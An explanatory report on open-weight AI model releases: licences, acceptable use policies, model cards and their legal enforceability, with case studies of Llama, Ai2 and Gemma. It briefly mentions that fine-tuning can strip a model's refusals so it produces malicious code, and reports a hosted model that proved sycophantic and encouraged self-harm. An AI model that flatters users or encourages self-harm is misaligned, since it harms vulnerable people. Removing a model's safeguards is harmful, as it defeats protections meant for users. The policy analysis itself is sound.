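# Non-binding safety guidance for openly released AI models

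## What providers publish with an open model, and which parts bind anyone

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Alibaba and many smaller developers release models this way, mostly through Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data sets. The provider (the company or institute that developed the model) also publishes a licence, a description of the model and its risks, and often a list of unwelcome uses or some advice for developers. Some sentences in these documents create legal duties for the people who use the model. The rest are non-binding guidance, meaning descriptions, warnings and recommendations that a user can ignore without giving the provider a legal claim.

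Most of the models that people call "open source" do not meet the standard definition of the term, which the Open Source Initiative maintains. Besides the weights, the definition requires the training code, detailed information about the training data, and freedom to use the system for any purpose. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the data and the training pipeline. A model whose licence forbids certain uses also fails the definition, however much the provider publishes.

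### What a provider gives up at download

A company can also keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests to the model, which allows it to enforce its rules to some extent without going to court. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers of such a host: it can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. In January 2024, OpenAI cited its usage policies when it banned the account of a developer who had built a chatbot to imitate the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips in conversations with voters (Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2024).

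None of these powers extends to a copy on someone else's computer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further) to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor revoke access. A provider can delete the files from its download page, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people can still obtain the model if others have stored or rehosted it. A corrected version helps only where downstream developers, the people who build on, modify or re-share the model, choose to install it.

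*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) compares two releases. One was a hosted model that outside evaluators found, after launch, to be excessively sycophantic and prone to encouraging self-harm. Its developer could reverse the release. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which Hugging Face users were downloading more than three million times a month.

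Whoever runs a copy of an open model takes on the work a host would have done. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights* that companies that self-host become responsible for usage monitoring, content safeguards and security, often without any promise from the provider to cover losses. The provider can then influence how the model is used only through its safety training, which a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove, and through whatever documents it published with the model.

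### The documents in a release

The licence gives permission to use, copy and change the model. Many providers choose a permissive licence, a standard open-source text such as Apache 2.0 or MIT that allows any use. Even a permissive licence requires anyone who passes the material on to include the licence text and preserve the copyright and attribution notices (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). Other providers write their own licences, with limits on commercial use, rules on branding, or use restrictions, which forbid named uses such as impersonation or weapons work. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) are ready-made licences with use restrictions. They allow free reuse but require each recipient to pass the restrictions on.

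An acceptable use policy is a list of forbidden uses. Some providers build it into the licence, as Meta does for its Llama models. Others publish it separately, which leaves its legal force doubtful. Alibaba, for example, releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a usage policy on its website. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no reference to that policy in the models' cards or licences. They also argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no legal room for such a list, because it grants broad rights and already contains all the conditions for redistributing the work. Providers use the looser term "usage policy" for both long lists of prohibitions and brief statements of expected conduct, and the term doesn't indicate whether a document is legally binding.

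A model card is a document that describes a model's intended uses, limits, test results and known risks. It often lists out-of-scope uses, which are uses the provider did not intend. In its card for gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI states that the models are not intended for diagnosing or treating disease.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, while they were at Google, as a standard way to report how a model performs and where it falls short. After members of the group moved to Hugging Face, the platform made the card a text file at the front of each model's page, with a header that software can read. In January 2026, Chae and colleagues found that 498 of the site's 500 most-downloaded models had cards, 425 had explicit licences and 106 had acceptable use policies.

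A responsible-use guide advises downstream developers on how to build a product around the model, whereas a model card describes the model itself. The guide covers what to test, which filters to add, and when to keep a person in charge of a decision. These protections are system-level safeguards, which developers add around the model, as opposed to behaviour that the provider trained into the weights.

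### Three ways a sentence can bind

A sentence can bind users if it is a condition of a licence to something the provider owns. Copyright lets an owner stop others from copying a work, and a licence permits copying on certain terms. The leading American case, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), concerned free software for controlling model trains. Katzer copied and modified some of Jacobsen's files without describing the changes or including the licence information, both of which the licence required. The trial court treated this as at most a breach of contract. *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses* (Berquist, 2008) reports that the appeals court disagreed because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met those terms, so copying without meeting them was not permitted and infringed the copyright. If the terms had been only promises, or covenants, Jacobsen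 would have had only the remedies of contract law.

The condition must also be connected to a right that copyright protects. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a dispute over the game *World of Warcraft*, another appeals court compared two of the game's rules. Making an unauthorised derivative of the game would infringe copyright, but harassing other players might break a promise to Blizzard without violating any of its exclusive rights. A ban on using a model for impersonation looks more like the harassment rule. Henderson and Lemley also think copyright probably does not cover weights at all, because they are functional and an automated process produces them. The Open Source Initiative leaves the question open, saying that weights "may be free by their nature".

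A sentence can also bind as a contract promise, which requires an agreement but doesn't require the provider to own anything. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official repository has to click to accept the terms, and American courts generally hold people to terms they had reasonable notice of. Courts are more sceptical when the terms were only linked at the foot of a page and the user had no reason to notice the link.

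The agreement binds only those who made it, a rule lawyers call privity. In Henderson and Lemley's words, "IP rights operate against the world, but contracts don't." If one person accepts a provider's terms and passes the model to a second, the provider may have a claim against the first for sharing it in breach of those terms, or for helping the second to evade them. The provider ordinarily has no claim against the second person. Courts have sometimes enforced contract terms against later holders of a particular object or piece of software, but they generally disfavour such arrangements, especially where the party imposing the terms has no ownership interest in what was passed on.

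Statutes can also create binding duties. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed in 2024, orders certain providers of generative AI to require, by contract, that licensees keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the statute itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system. Other statutes require providers to publish certain information or penalise them for false statements. Under such laws, a model card can have legal consequences for the company that wrote it without binding its readers.

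A sentence that is not binding in any of these ways is guidance. For example, "Do not use this model to impersonate real people" may bind users as a term of the licence or of an agreement they clicked to accept. On a model card beside an Apache 2.0 licence, the same sentence is advice, although an impersonator may still break a general law against fraud.

Stern wording does not by itself make guidance binding. Ai2's *Responsible use guidelines* (2024), from a non-profit research institute in the United States, open with the statement that they "govern your use" of its models. They list many disallowed uses and reserve a right to terminate access. Whether they bind a particular person still depends on whether that person agreed to them or a licence incorporates them, and Ai2 cannot cut off access to weights that person has already downloaded to their own machine.

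### One model, four parties

Suppose provider A releases a model under its own licence, which incorporates an acceptable use policy. Every visitor to A's page must click to accept the licence. A also publishes a model card and a responsible-use guide. B downloads everything from A's page and gives C a complete copy. C fine-tunes the model and uploads the result under a new name, without any of the documents. D finds C's version and builds a product on it.

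| | B, who downloads from A | C, who gets A's files from B | D, who uses C's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence conditions | Apply if A owns a copyright in the weights | Apply on the same basis | D never sees them, but faces an infringement claim if A owns a copyright |
| Contract promises, including the acceptable use policy | Bind B, who clicked to accept | Doubtful: C could read them but clicked nothing | Do not bind D, who agreed to nothing |
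| Model card and responsible-use guide | Available to read | Available to read, until C drops them | Absent, unless D traces the model back to A |

Whether anything A publishes can bind D depends on the first row. If A owns a copyright, D is copying without permission, and not knowing about the licence is no defence. If A owns none, A's rules bind only B and perhaps C. Only the general law then applies to what D does, and A may never learn that D exists.

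If A had chosen Apache 2.0, A's licence would have let D use the model for any purpose. C would have had to keep the licence text and the notices, but could have deleted the model card, because a permissive licence does not require anyone to keep it. Chae and colleagues propose to close this gap with a revised Apache licence that puts the model card in place of the copyright notice.

C's carelessness is common. Jewitt and colleagues traced permissively licensed models from Hugging Face into software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Even when a model came with a complete licence text and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it preserved the notice. The audit did not follow model cards, but it shows how rarely people pass on even the text a licence requires them to keep. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a related study of licence labels, recommends that owners who need compliance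 further down the chain add contract terms or gated access, meaning a download page that admits only approved users. In the example, a gate helps only if A turns B away, because it cannot keep the model from C or D once A has approved B.

Careful companies can recover some of the missing information themselves. Cooley advises clients to investigate the provenance and licensing history of any weights they obtain through an intermediary. If D does so, it may find A's page and the warnings that C left out.

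### What guidance can do without binding anyone

Guidance can inform careful users. A developer planning a medical product may change the plan after reading OpenAI's statement about diagnosis, even without the threat of a lawsuit. But the guidance has to reach the developer and be specific. Many model cards warn only that the model "may generate harmful content", which gives a developer nothing to test or guard against. Guidance also does little to stop users who intend harm, and a list of the model's weaknesses may even help them.

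Providers can also use this guidance to assign responsibility for safety. OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build and maintain the systems around the models and make their own decisions about keeping them safe. It added that some of those developers would need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products. This alerts developers to work that someone has to do, but it is only OpenAI's account of who should do it. A developer who never agreed to that division of responsibility owes the provider nothing under it, and a person harmed by the finished product has no reason to accept it either.

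A third use is to signal norms. By publishing a list of unacceptable uses, a provider shows other developers, and platforms such as Hugging Face, what it regards as abuse. Chae and colleagues argue that such policies can shape shared expectations where legal remedies are out of reach, and that a platform can act on them by delisting or removing a model. In that case, the platform enforces a document that has no force of its own. Critics of acceptable use policies object that private companies draw up these norms alone, and that the lists differ a good deal between companies. Where the lists differ, the argument about shared expectations is weaker.

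Finally, guidance creates a record, even if no user reads it. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, asked for comments on whether open models could harm fairness in fields such as health care and criminal justice. In its response, Meta pointed to its responsible-use guides and the acceptable use policy for Llama 2. Stability AI, which makes image generators, pointed to its model cards. A company can use such a record to show that it took care, though critics use the word "safetywashing" for documents that give this impression without making anything safer. A regulator or an injured person can also use the record later to establish which risks the company knew about when it released the weights and whether its public statements were true.

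## Meta's Llama licence: use restrictions written as enforceable terms

A provider that wants its warnings to bind users can write them into the licence. Researchers proposed this in 2018, and Meta later did it with Llama, its family of language models, first released in 2023. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta promises not to use it for a long list of purposes. Meta has described these prohibitions to the US government as a safeguard, but researchers linked to the Chinese military have built on Llama anyway. Courts have not yet answered, for AI models, the copyright and contract questions that determine whether Meta could enforce the prohibitions.

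### Responsible AI Licenses

Danish Contractor and colleagues set out the idea of the Responsible AI License (RAIL), with its "behavioral use clauses", in a 2022 paper. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) restated the case for such licences and counted how many developers had adopted them. Contractor co-wrote the 2024 paper, so it is partly the work of an advocate.

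McDuff and colleagues think governments are best equipped to handle a technology's long-term effects, but legislation is slow and new models appear every month. A licence can fill the gap immediately. A developer also knows things about a particular model that a general law can't easily take into account. For example, a translation system that gets many words wrong may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents. Its developer can forbid medical use, although no legislature would write a rule for that one system. Before ready-made licences existed, a small research team that couldn't afford a custom agreement had to release its model without restrictions or keep it private. McDuff and colleagues say model cards are useful for informing people but have no explicit enforcement mechanism.

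Two releases in the summer of 2022 made the licences popular. BLOOM, a multilingual language model from the BigScience research project, has a licence that forbids using it to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether a person will commit a crime. Stable Diffusion's developers turned risks from the image generator's model card into prohibitions, and described the licence as a way to prevent misuse "as informed by the model card".

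In September 2022, 209 model repositories on Hugging Face carried a RAIL licence, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024, McDuff and colleagues counted 41,700, or 24%, and another 3,566 under the Llama 2 licence. Only Apache 2.0 was more common than RAIL, at 38.1%. By downloads, RAIL ranked fourth, behind Apache, MIT and the Creative Commons licences. Image generators were the largest group of RAIL models because of Stable Diffusion. RAIL requires anyone who modifies a model to pass the restrictions on, so many developers of RAIL models had probably kept the licence they received rather than choosing one.

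Almost all of the seven licences that McDuff and colleagues compared had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and illegal conduct, but developers added others to suit their fields. A roboticist wanted a ban on physical destruction, which a language model's licence needs less. Another developer told the researchers that licensing was "not our expertise". McDuff and colleagues concluded that the field needed standard clauses, with room for variation in areas such as medicine, because users who can't tell licences apart are unlikely to follow them.

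### Llama's licence, policy and guide

Meta gave the first Llama model, in February 2023, only to researchers whose applications it approved. Starting with Llama 2, released that July, it let almost anyone download the weights after accepting a licence. Meta wrote this licence itself, unlike the RAILs. It allows commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a help page for developers, calls it a "bespoke commercial license".

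According to Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E*, the download page for one of the Llama 4 models, the licence requires every user to "adhere to the Acceptable Use Policy". It also incorporates that policy "by reference", a standard legal way to make a separate document part of an agreement. The Llama 3.2 licence has the same requirement. Without such a clause, the policy would have the same doubtful status as Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen.

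Under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree that they will not "use, or allow others to use" the model for the listed purposes. The list in Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* includes violence, terrorism, the exploitation of children, harassment, impersonation without consent and the unlicensed practice of a profession. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also requires developers to "appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers" of their systems. This gives the model card some indirect force, because a developer who has read about a danger there can hardly deny knowing about it, and may breach the licence by not disclosing it to end users.

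Meta's advice on building products is in a separate Developer Use Guide, its current responsible-use guide. Developers must follow the licence and the policy, but Meta says only that they "should" take advantage of the guide's best practices, so a developer who skips a recommended test does not breach any agreement with Meta.

Some of Meta's other advice explains what the prohibitions mean. For example, the policy forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure. Meta says this means an electricity company may not use Llama to help manage a city's grid, but infrastructure operators may use it for unrelated work. This advice is useful to a careful company, but it is Meta's interpretation of the terms and isn't part of the licence.

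The licence also has rules for keeping its terms attached to the model. Anyone who redistributes Llama, or a product that contains it, must provide a copy of the licence and display "Built with Llama". Copies of the model itself must include Meta's copyright notice. If everyone complied, each new recipient would learn what Meta forbids.

Meta says that once someone has downloaded a Llama model, it cannot see the user's prompts or the model's outputs unless the user publishes them or sends them to Meta. Meta therefore relies on other people to report violations of its use restrictions.

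### The exclusion of European licensees

With Llama 3.2, in September 2024, Meta added a restriction based on where licensees are located rather than how they use the model. The use policy withholds the licence for the multimodal versions, which accept images as well as text, from individuals domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Two months earlier, Meta had said it would hold back multimodal models from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Meta also used a technical barrier to block access. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* recorded a notice on the Hugging Face model pages that Meta had "disallowed access to this model in the EU".

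The exclusion depends on where a company has its headquarters. A company based in Texas can have developers in its Berlin office work with the model and can sell the resulting product in Germany. A company based in Berlin cannot build the same product, even for customers in Texas, but its staff may use the Texan company's product because the exclusion exempts end users. Meta explains most of these distinctions to developers, including the rule that a non-European company must keep its EU affiliates out of development and distribution.

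Under an acceptable use policy, a licensee normally makes a promise to the licensor, but here Meta refuses to grant a licence at all. A Berlin company that obtained the weights from a third party, without accepting Meta's terms, would have promised Meta nothing. To stop it, Meta would need a right it could enforce against parties with whom it has no contract.

### A safeguard on paper and a military chatbot

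In its 2024 response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), quoted by Henderson and Lemley, Meta said that its responsible-use guides "help downstream developers measure impact" and that the Llama 2 policy "prohibits specific high risk use cases". Only the policy contains prohibitions, and Meta did not explain how it would find or stop a developer who ignored them. The NTIA mentioned, as one policy option, that a government agency could review and approve licences before a provider released any weights.

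In November 2024, Reuters reported on a Chinese paper from that June about a chatbot named ChatBIT. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which belong to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. They fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model to process intelligence and answer military questions. Meta's policy forbade military uses, warfare and espionage. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to the policy, and that a single, outdated model mattered little given China's heavy investment in AI.

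Meta could do little more than object. It had no account to close and no way to recall the files. Chinese military institutes could have disregarded a judgment from a United States court. The researchers may not have agreed to any terms, because the weights of the first Llama models leaked in March 2023 and anyone could download them without applying to Meta.

A few days after the report, Meta announced that US government agencies and contractors working on defence and national security, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama. Meta treated this as an exception to its policy and soon extended it to close allies. It now invites government agencies and their partners to request permission for uses the policy forbids, and decides case by case.

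The ban on military use therefore affected the parties that were willing to respect it. An American defence contractor, with lawyers and a reputation to protect, waited for Meta's permission, while the researchers in China went ahead without it.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley examined each legal route a provider might use to enforce terms like these. Copyright would be the most useful because, in the earlier example, it would give provider A a claim even against D, who built a product on C's copy without seeing A's terms.

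American copyright law protects only works with a human author. For AI-generated material, the US Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over the work. It compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist, because the client says what to depict and the artist decides how. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is much the same. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the individual weights. The weights also function as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and the Copyright Act does not protect procedures, whatever form they take.

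Copying a program's object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, infringes the copyright in the program even though people can't read the code. One could argue that copyright protects model weights in the same way. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand. The weights have no such human-written source.

An AI company could also argue that the weights are a compilation of the training data. Copyright protects compilations for their creative selection, and collecting whatever is available on the internet involves very little of that. The company also doesn't usually own the texts it collects. It could train a model to memorise some text that it does own, and claim that every copy of the model contains a copy of that text. But this argument would help the authors and newspapers that are suing AI companies on the theory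 that models contain copies of their works.

The software that runs a model may well have copyright protection. That wouldn't help A much, because D can run the same weights with someone else's program.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases. They cite scholars who reach similar views under Canadian and European law, but no court judgment about model weights, so a court could still disagree. Even if it did, A might be able to enforce only part of its licence through copyright. The duty to include the licence and the notice in every copy of Llama has the connection to copyright that *MDY v. Blizzard* requires, because copyright controls copying and distribution, but the bans on harmful uses may lack that connection.

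If nobody owns the weights, the reasoning of *Jacobsen v. Katzer* no longer helps A, because D needs no permission to copy them. The Berlin company has no licence, but it wouldn't need one either if European courts took the same view. Those courts would also have to consider the EU's separate database right, which has no American equivalent.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even without a copyright, A still has its agreement with B, who clicked to accept. But contract law is state law, and the federal Copyright Act displaces, or preempts, state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. Otherwise, a company could use standard terms to control facts and ideas that Congress left free for everyone.

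Courts disagree about how far copyright law preempts contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Zeidenberg had bought a telephone database on disc and sold access to the listings online, although the licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, which restricts everyone. Many courts follow this decision, under which copyright law preempts hardly any contract claims.

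The federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view in *Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying the transcriptions and showing them in search results, which drew visitors away from Genius. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service. The court rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control the reproduction of text, which copyright law already governs.

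In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a trial judge in California, William Alsup, asked whether enforcing a contract would obstruct the aims of the Copyright Act. Bright Data had collected and sold public posts from the social network X. X doesn't own its users' posts, and it based its claim on its terms of use. Alsup found that the claim would let X exclude others from material it had no right to control, deprive them of the defence of fair use, and take information out of the public domain. In his view, X was using standard terms to build a "private copyright system".

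If A sued B for using the model to impersonate a politician, B's click to accept the licence would probably be enough for the claim to proceed in Chicago. In New York, or before a judge who shared Alsup's view, A would need to show that the dispute was about something other than copying.

Terms that restrict competition are harder to enforce. The Llama 2 licence barred users from using the model's output to improve any other large language model. Henderson and Lemley see a close parallel with *Genius*, since a provider that sued over such a term would be trying to control copies of text it doesn't own. Courts can also refuse to enforce a contract that harms competition, and a judge may have little sympathy for a company that trained its own model on other people's writing. Meta removed the restriction with Llama 3.1, and developers may now train other models on Llama's output if they put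 "Llama" at the beginning of the new model's name.

Responsible-use terms have a better chance of not being displaced by copyright law. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects a person's identity, which copyright does not cover. Henderson and Lemley draw on a case that surfers brought against the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch. The company had used a photograph of the surfers in its advertising, named them, and sold copies of the T-shirts they wore in it. Their claims survived because the company had exploited their identities as well as reproducing a photograph. Judge Alsup also accepted that copyright law would not displace privacy laws.

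A's claim against B over the fake politician might therefore survive. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific terms that have little to do with copying to be the most likely to survive, though they warn that even some of these could fail under Alsup's reasoning. A would then have to prove its loss. B's impersonation mainly harmed the politician and the voters, so it is hard to say what A should receive.

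### The parties who never agreed

The licence is harder to enforce against C and D than against B. C removed the documents but may never have agreed to keep them, and D has no contract with A at all. A's only clear contract is with B, who followed its rules. An open licence invites people to share the model, so B broke no promise by giving C the files with the licence included. Llama users promise not to "allow others" to misuse the model, which might make B answerable if B knew what C was planning, though that could be hard to prove.

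The law against hacking does not fill the gap either. Suppose D fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing requests for malicious code. Some scholars have suggested that bypassing such a safeguard could violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with lawful access to a computer system does not violate the statute merely by misusing that access. D also already has every part of the model, so there is no restricted part left to access.

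The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. The Copyright Office's position is that the ban does not cover bypassing a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning.

### Takedown notices and the absence of lawsuits

Meta came closest to legal enforcement after Llama leaked in March 2023. The DMCA lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing material without first going to court, and Meta sent such requests to get unofficial copies of Llama taken down. Some recipients contested the requests, copies kept appearing, and Meta eventually gave up. Under the DMCA, a website can restore contested material unless the claimant sues, so sending more requests could have forced Meta to defend its copyright in the weights in court. The requests also concerned the sharing of files, not harmful uses of the model.

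When their article appeared in the *Indiana Law Journal* in 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model creator that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms. There had been obvious opportunities to do so, since almost every licence for models like Stable Diffusion prohibits making sexual images of people without their consent, and many users had made them anyway. Expense alone can't explain the lack of lawsuits, because some of the providers are among the largest companies in the world.

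Henderson and Lemley think the weakness of the legal case and the providers' other interests are a better explanation. AI companies are defending themselves against claims that they scraped websites in violation of the sites' terms. If they persuaded a court to enforce standard terms strictly, their opponents could cite the decision against them. Meta also has reason to fear losing, because it wants to keep scrapers off Facebook and Instagram, and a failed suit over Llama could strengthen the precedents that scrapers rely on.

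Supporters of use restrictions can reply that a term may influence people even if it never reaches a court. Henderson and Lemley partly agree, noting that a company may obey a doubtful term to avoid a long lawsuit, even one it would probably win. They also cite the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to contracts the law would not enforce. Machine-learning researchers seem to take licence terms particularly seriously.

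McDuff and colleagues believe that clauses would have more influence if they were consistent across many licences rather than confusingly varied. However, their evidence is about developers who choose a licence. They counted licence labels and interviewed four people who had released AI projects under such terms, but didn't measure whether the restrictions changed how anyone used a model. The American defence contractors offer some evidence that restrictions work on cautious companies, and ChatBIT suggests that they have little effect on determined users beyond the reach of American courts.

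Such terms can also influence people in harmful ways. The use policy for Llama 3.2 forbids intentionally removing the model's safety measures and makes no exception for research. A university researcher testing how easily the safeguards can be removed has to consider this clause, while someone who wants to make malicious software will ignore it. Henderson and Lemley add that some prohibitions, such as a blanket ban on medical diagnosis, could do harm if everyone obeyed them.

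Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid, because companies write these rules alone. Public authorities can enforce such laws against people who never saw a licence. In August 2024, the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to create sexual images of people without their consent. The suit relied on a California statute on unfair business practices, so the City Attorney did not need to show that the operators had accepted anyone's terms. If D's product did the same in California, D could face a similar suit.

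### Meta's licences after Llama

Meta now uses different kinds of licence for different models, and it again wrote its own for its largest open-weight model, which has 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes this licence as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. In the announcement's safety section, Meta points to additional safety training, tests for severe risks and the model card. If the licence requires other developers to pay, Meta may find that requirement easier to enforce than a ban on certain uses, at least against developers who accepted the licence. Courts have often let claims over a promise to pay go ahead, even where they apply preemption strictly.

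Two months earlier, in August 2026, Meta had released a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Developers had long complained about Meta's custom terms. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean" licence as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". For this model, Meta gave up the kind of restriction it had once cited to the NTIA. Ai2 and Google have done the same for models of their own.

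## Ai2 and Google: replacing use restrictions with guidance

Ai2 and Google both released AI models or data under use restrictions that they meant to enforce, and both later switched to permissive licences. Ai2 switched in 2024, within months of first using licences it had designed itself. Google switched in April 2026 with Gemma 4, after releasing three generations of open-weight models under custom terms. Ai2 now publishes a long list of disallowed uses outside its licences, while Google offers Gemma 4 developers only general advice.

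### The ImpACT licences

In 2023 Ai2 was preparing OLMo, a language model whose training data and code it planned to publish along with the weights. Its staff worried that laws such as the EU AI Act might take years to have any effect. In *The AI2 ImpACT License Project*, Dumas, Nam and colleagues argued that licences could encourage responsible use sooner because they "create enforceable legal obligations between the grantor and the user". They based their licences on the RAILs and named them after four of Ai2's values: impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency.

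Ai2 chose licences by risk, whereas developers usually choose them by the type of material, with one for software and another for data. Dumas and colleagues pointed out that a dataset of health records can do more harm than a dataset of public information, although both would ordinarily have the same licence. A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists therefore scored each model or dataset on the likelihood and severity of various harms, including discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, fraud and misplaced trust in chatbots. The group also considered how novel the material was, and then rated it low, medium or high risk.

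According to Ai2's summary of the licences, anyone could use the material and build on it, but its risk rating determined what they could share. They could share low-risk material and anything they made from it. With medium-risk material, they could share only what they had made from it, and with high-risk material they could share neither. The high-risk licence would have helped with the problem of users who never agreed to a licence. In the earlier example, B could not have given the model to C without breaking its agreement with Ai2, so every lawful user would have got the model directly from Ai2.

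The use restrictions applied to all three ratings. Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024) lists six:

- weapons and nuclear technology
- military surveillance, including research on it
- publishing machine-written text without saying that a machine wrote it
- live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
- fully automated decisions without proper safeguards
- predictions in policing, justice or immigration, such as who will commit a crime

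In drafting the list, Dumas and colleagues considered which uses existing law might already cover and which terms might be too ambiguous to enforce. The same part of the binding licence also contains guidance on academic cheating, under the separate heading "Expectations". The drafters worded this guidance differently from the prohibitions. Users "will not" use the model for weapons, whereas Ai2 "expects" them not to submit a model's output as their own academic work.

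Anyone who shared the material had to make the restrictions an enforceable part of their agreement with the next recipient. They also had to complete a derivative impact report, a public form about what they had built, including its intended uses, its sources of data and funding, and the energy consumed. Ai2 described it as a quick version of a model card that would take a few minutes. Developers might have feared that an honest report would give someone grounds to sue them, so a licensee who sued another developer over the contents of a report lost the licence. This did not protect developers from lawsuits by injured people who had never used Ai2's material, because they had no licence to lose.

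Dumas and colleagues acknowledged that the restrictions would be hard to enforce. They planned to rely mainly on community norms and less on lawsuits. A user who broke the restrictions had 30 days to correct the violation. After that, Ai2 could end the licence, require the user to delete the material and name the user publicly. Licensees also agreed in advance that a violation would cause Ai2 "irreparable harm" and that Ai2 could ask a court to order them to stop. This clause addressed the difficulty of proving a loss, but a court would still decide whether to grant the order.

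### Dolma, OLMo and the guidelines

Ai2 first used an ImpACT licence in August 2023 for Dolma, the collection of text it used to train OLMo. According to Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024), researchers then used Dolma in ways Ai2 had not expected. Some tried to predict which data the developers of closed models had used. Others trained multilingual models or tested cheaper training methods. Their feedback persuaded Ai2 that this work needed a more flexible licence.

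Ai2 did not specify which terms had caused trouble, but its summary of the licences suggests that the terms on derivatives did. Ai2 counted any model trained on its data as a derivative, so a researcher who wanted to publish a small experimental model trained on part of Dolma had to file a report and bind every recipient to the restrictions.

Ai2 had planned to use the ImpACT licences for OLMo as well, but it released the first OLMo models in February 2024 under Apache 2.0. On 15 April it moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a standard data licence that requires little more than attribution. People who had downloaded Dolma under the old terms could switch to the new ones without downloading it again. Ai2 said it still stood by responsible AI, and noted that it had tried to remove personal information and hateful content from Dolma. This filtering gives some protection even if users never read a licence.

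In June 2024 Ai2 published its Responsible Use Guidelines. Their list of disallowed uses is much longer than the one in the ImpACT licences, and much of it is vaguer. It includes political campaigning, automated posting on social media, and belittling victims of serious harm "even if unintentional". It doesn't mention weapons, military surveillance or biometric identification, which were three of the six ImpACT restrictions. A court would struggle to apply a ban on unintentional belittling, but that matters less for guidelines than for a licence.

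The guidelines also exempt any use that is solely for scientific research and development, so a researcher may remove a model's safety training to study it. Llama 3.2's use policy has no such exception.

Suppose a political consultant downloads OLMo to write campaign messages. Ai2's guidelines, which "govern your use" of its models, disallow political campaigning, but the Apache 2.0 licence irrevocably permits the consultant to use the model for any purpose. Chae and colleagues note that Apache 2.0 does not require users to accept it, so downloading a model under that licence does not mean accepting a separate list of prohibitions. Ai2 would have to show that the consultant agreed to the guidelines some other way and explain why they override the licence. Courts commonly interpret unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them.

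Ai2's guidelines cover both its downloadable models and datasets and the applications it runs on its own servers. The phrase "govern your use" makes more sense for the applications, because Ai2 can enforce its rules there by blocking a user.

Ai2 can also strengthen its position by asking users to agree to its guidelines before they download a model, as it did for at least one model on Hugging Face. In June 2024 a user, Mihaiii, reported in *The link to the AI2 responsible user guidelines is broken* that the link on the download page did not work, and Ai2 supplied a working one. While the link was broken, people who agreed to the guidelines could not open them from that page.

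### Gemma's original terms

Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024 under its own terms, which still apply to the generations before Gemma 4. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), anyone who uses a Gemma model agrees to the terms "regardless of the source" of the copy. Google was trying to bind people like D, but the wording doesn't help if they never see the terms.

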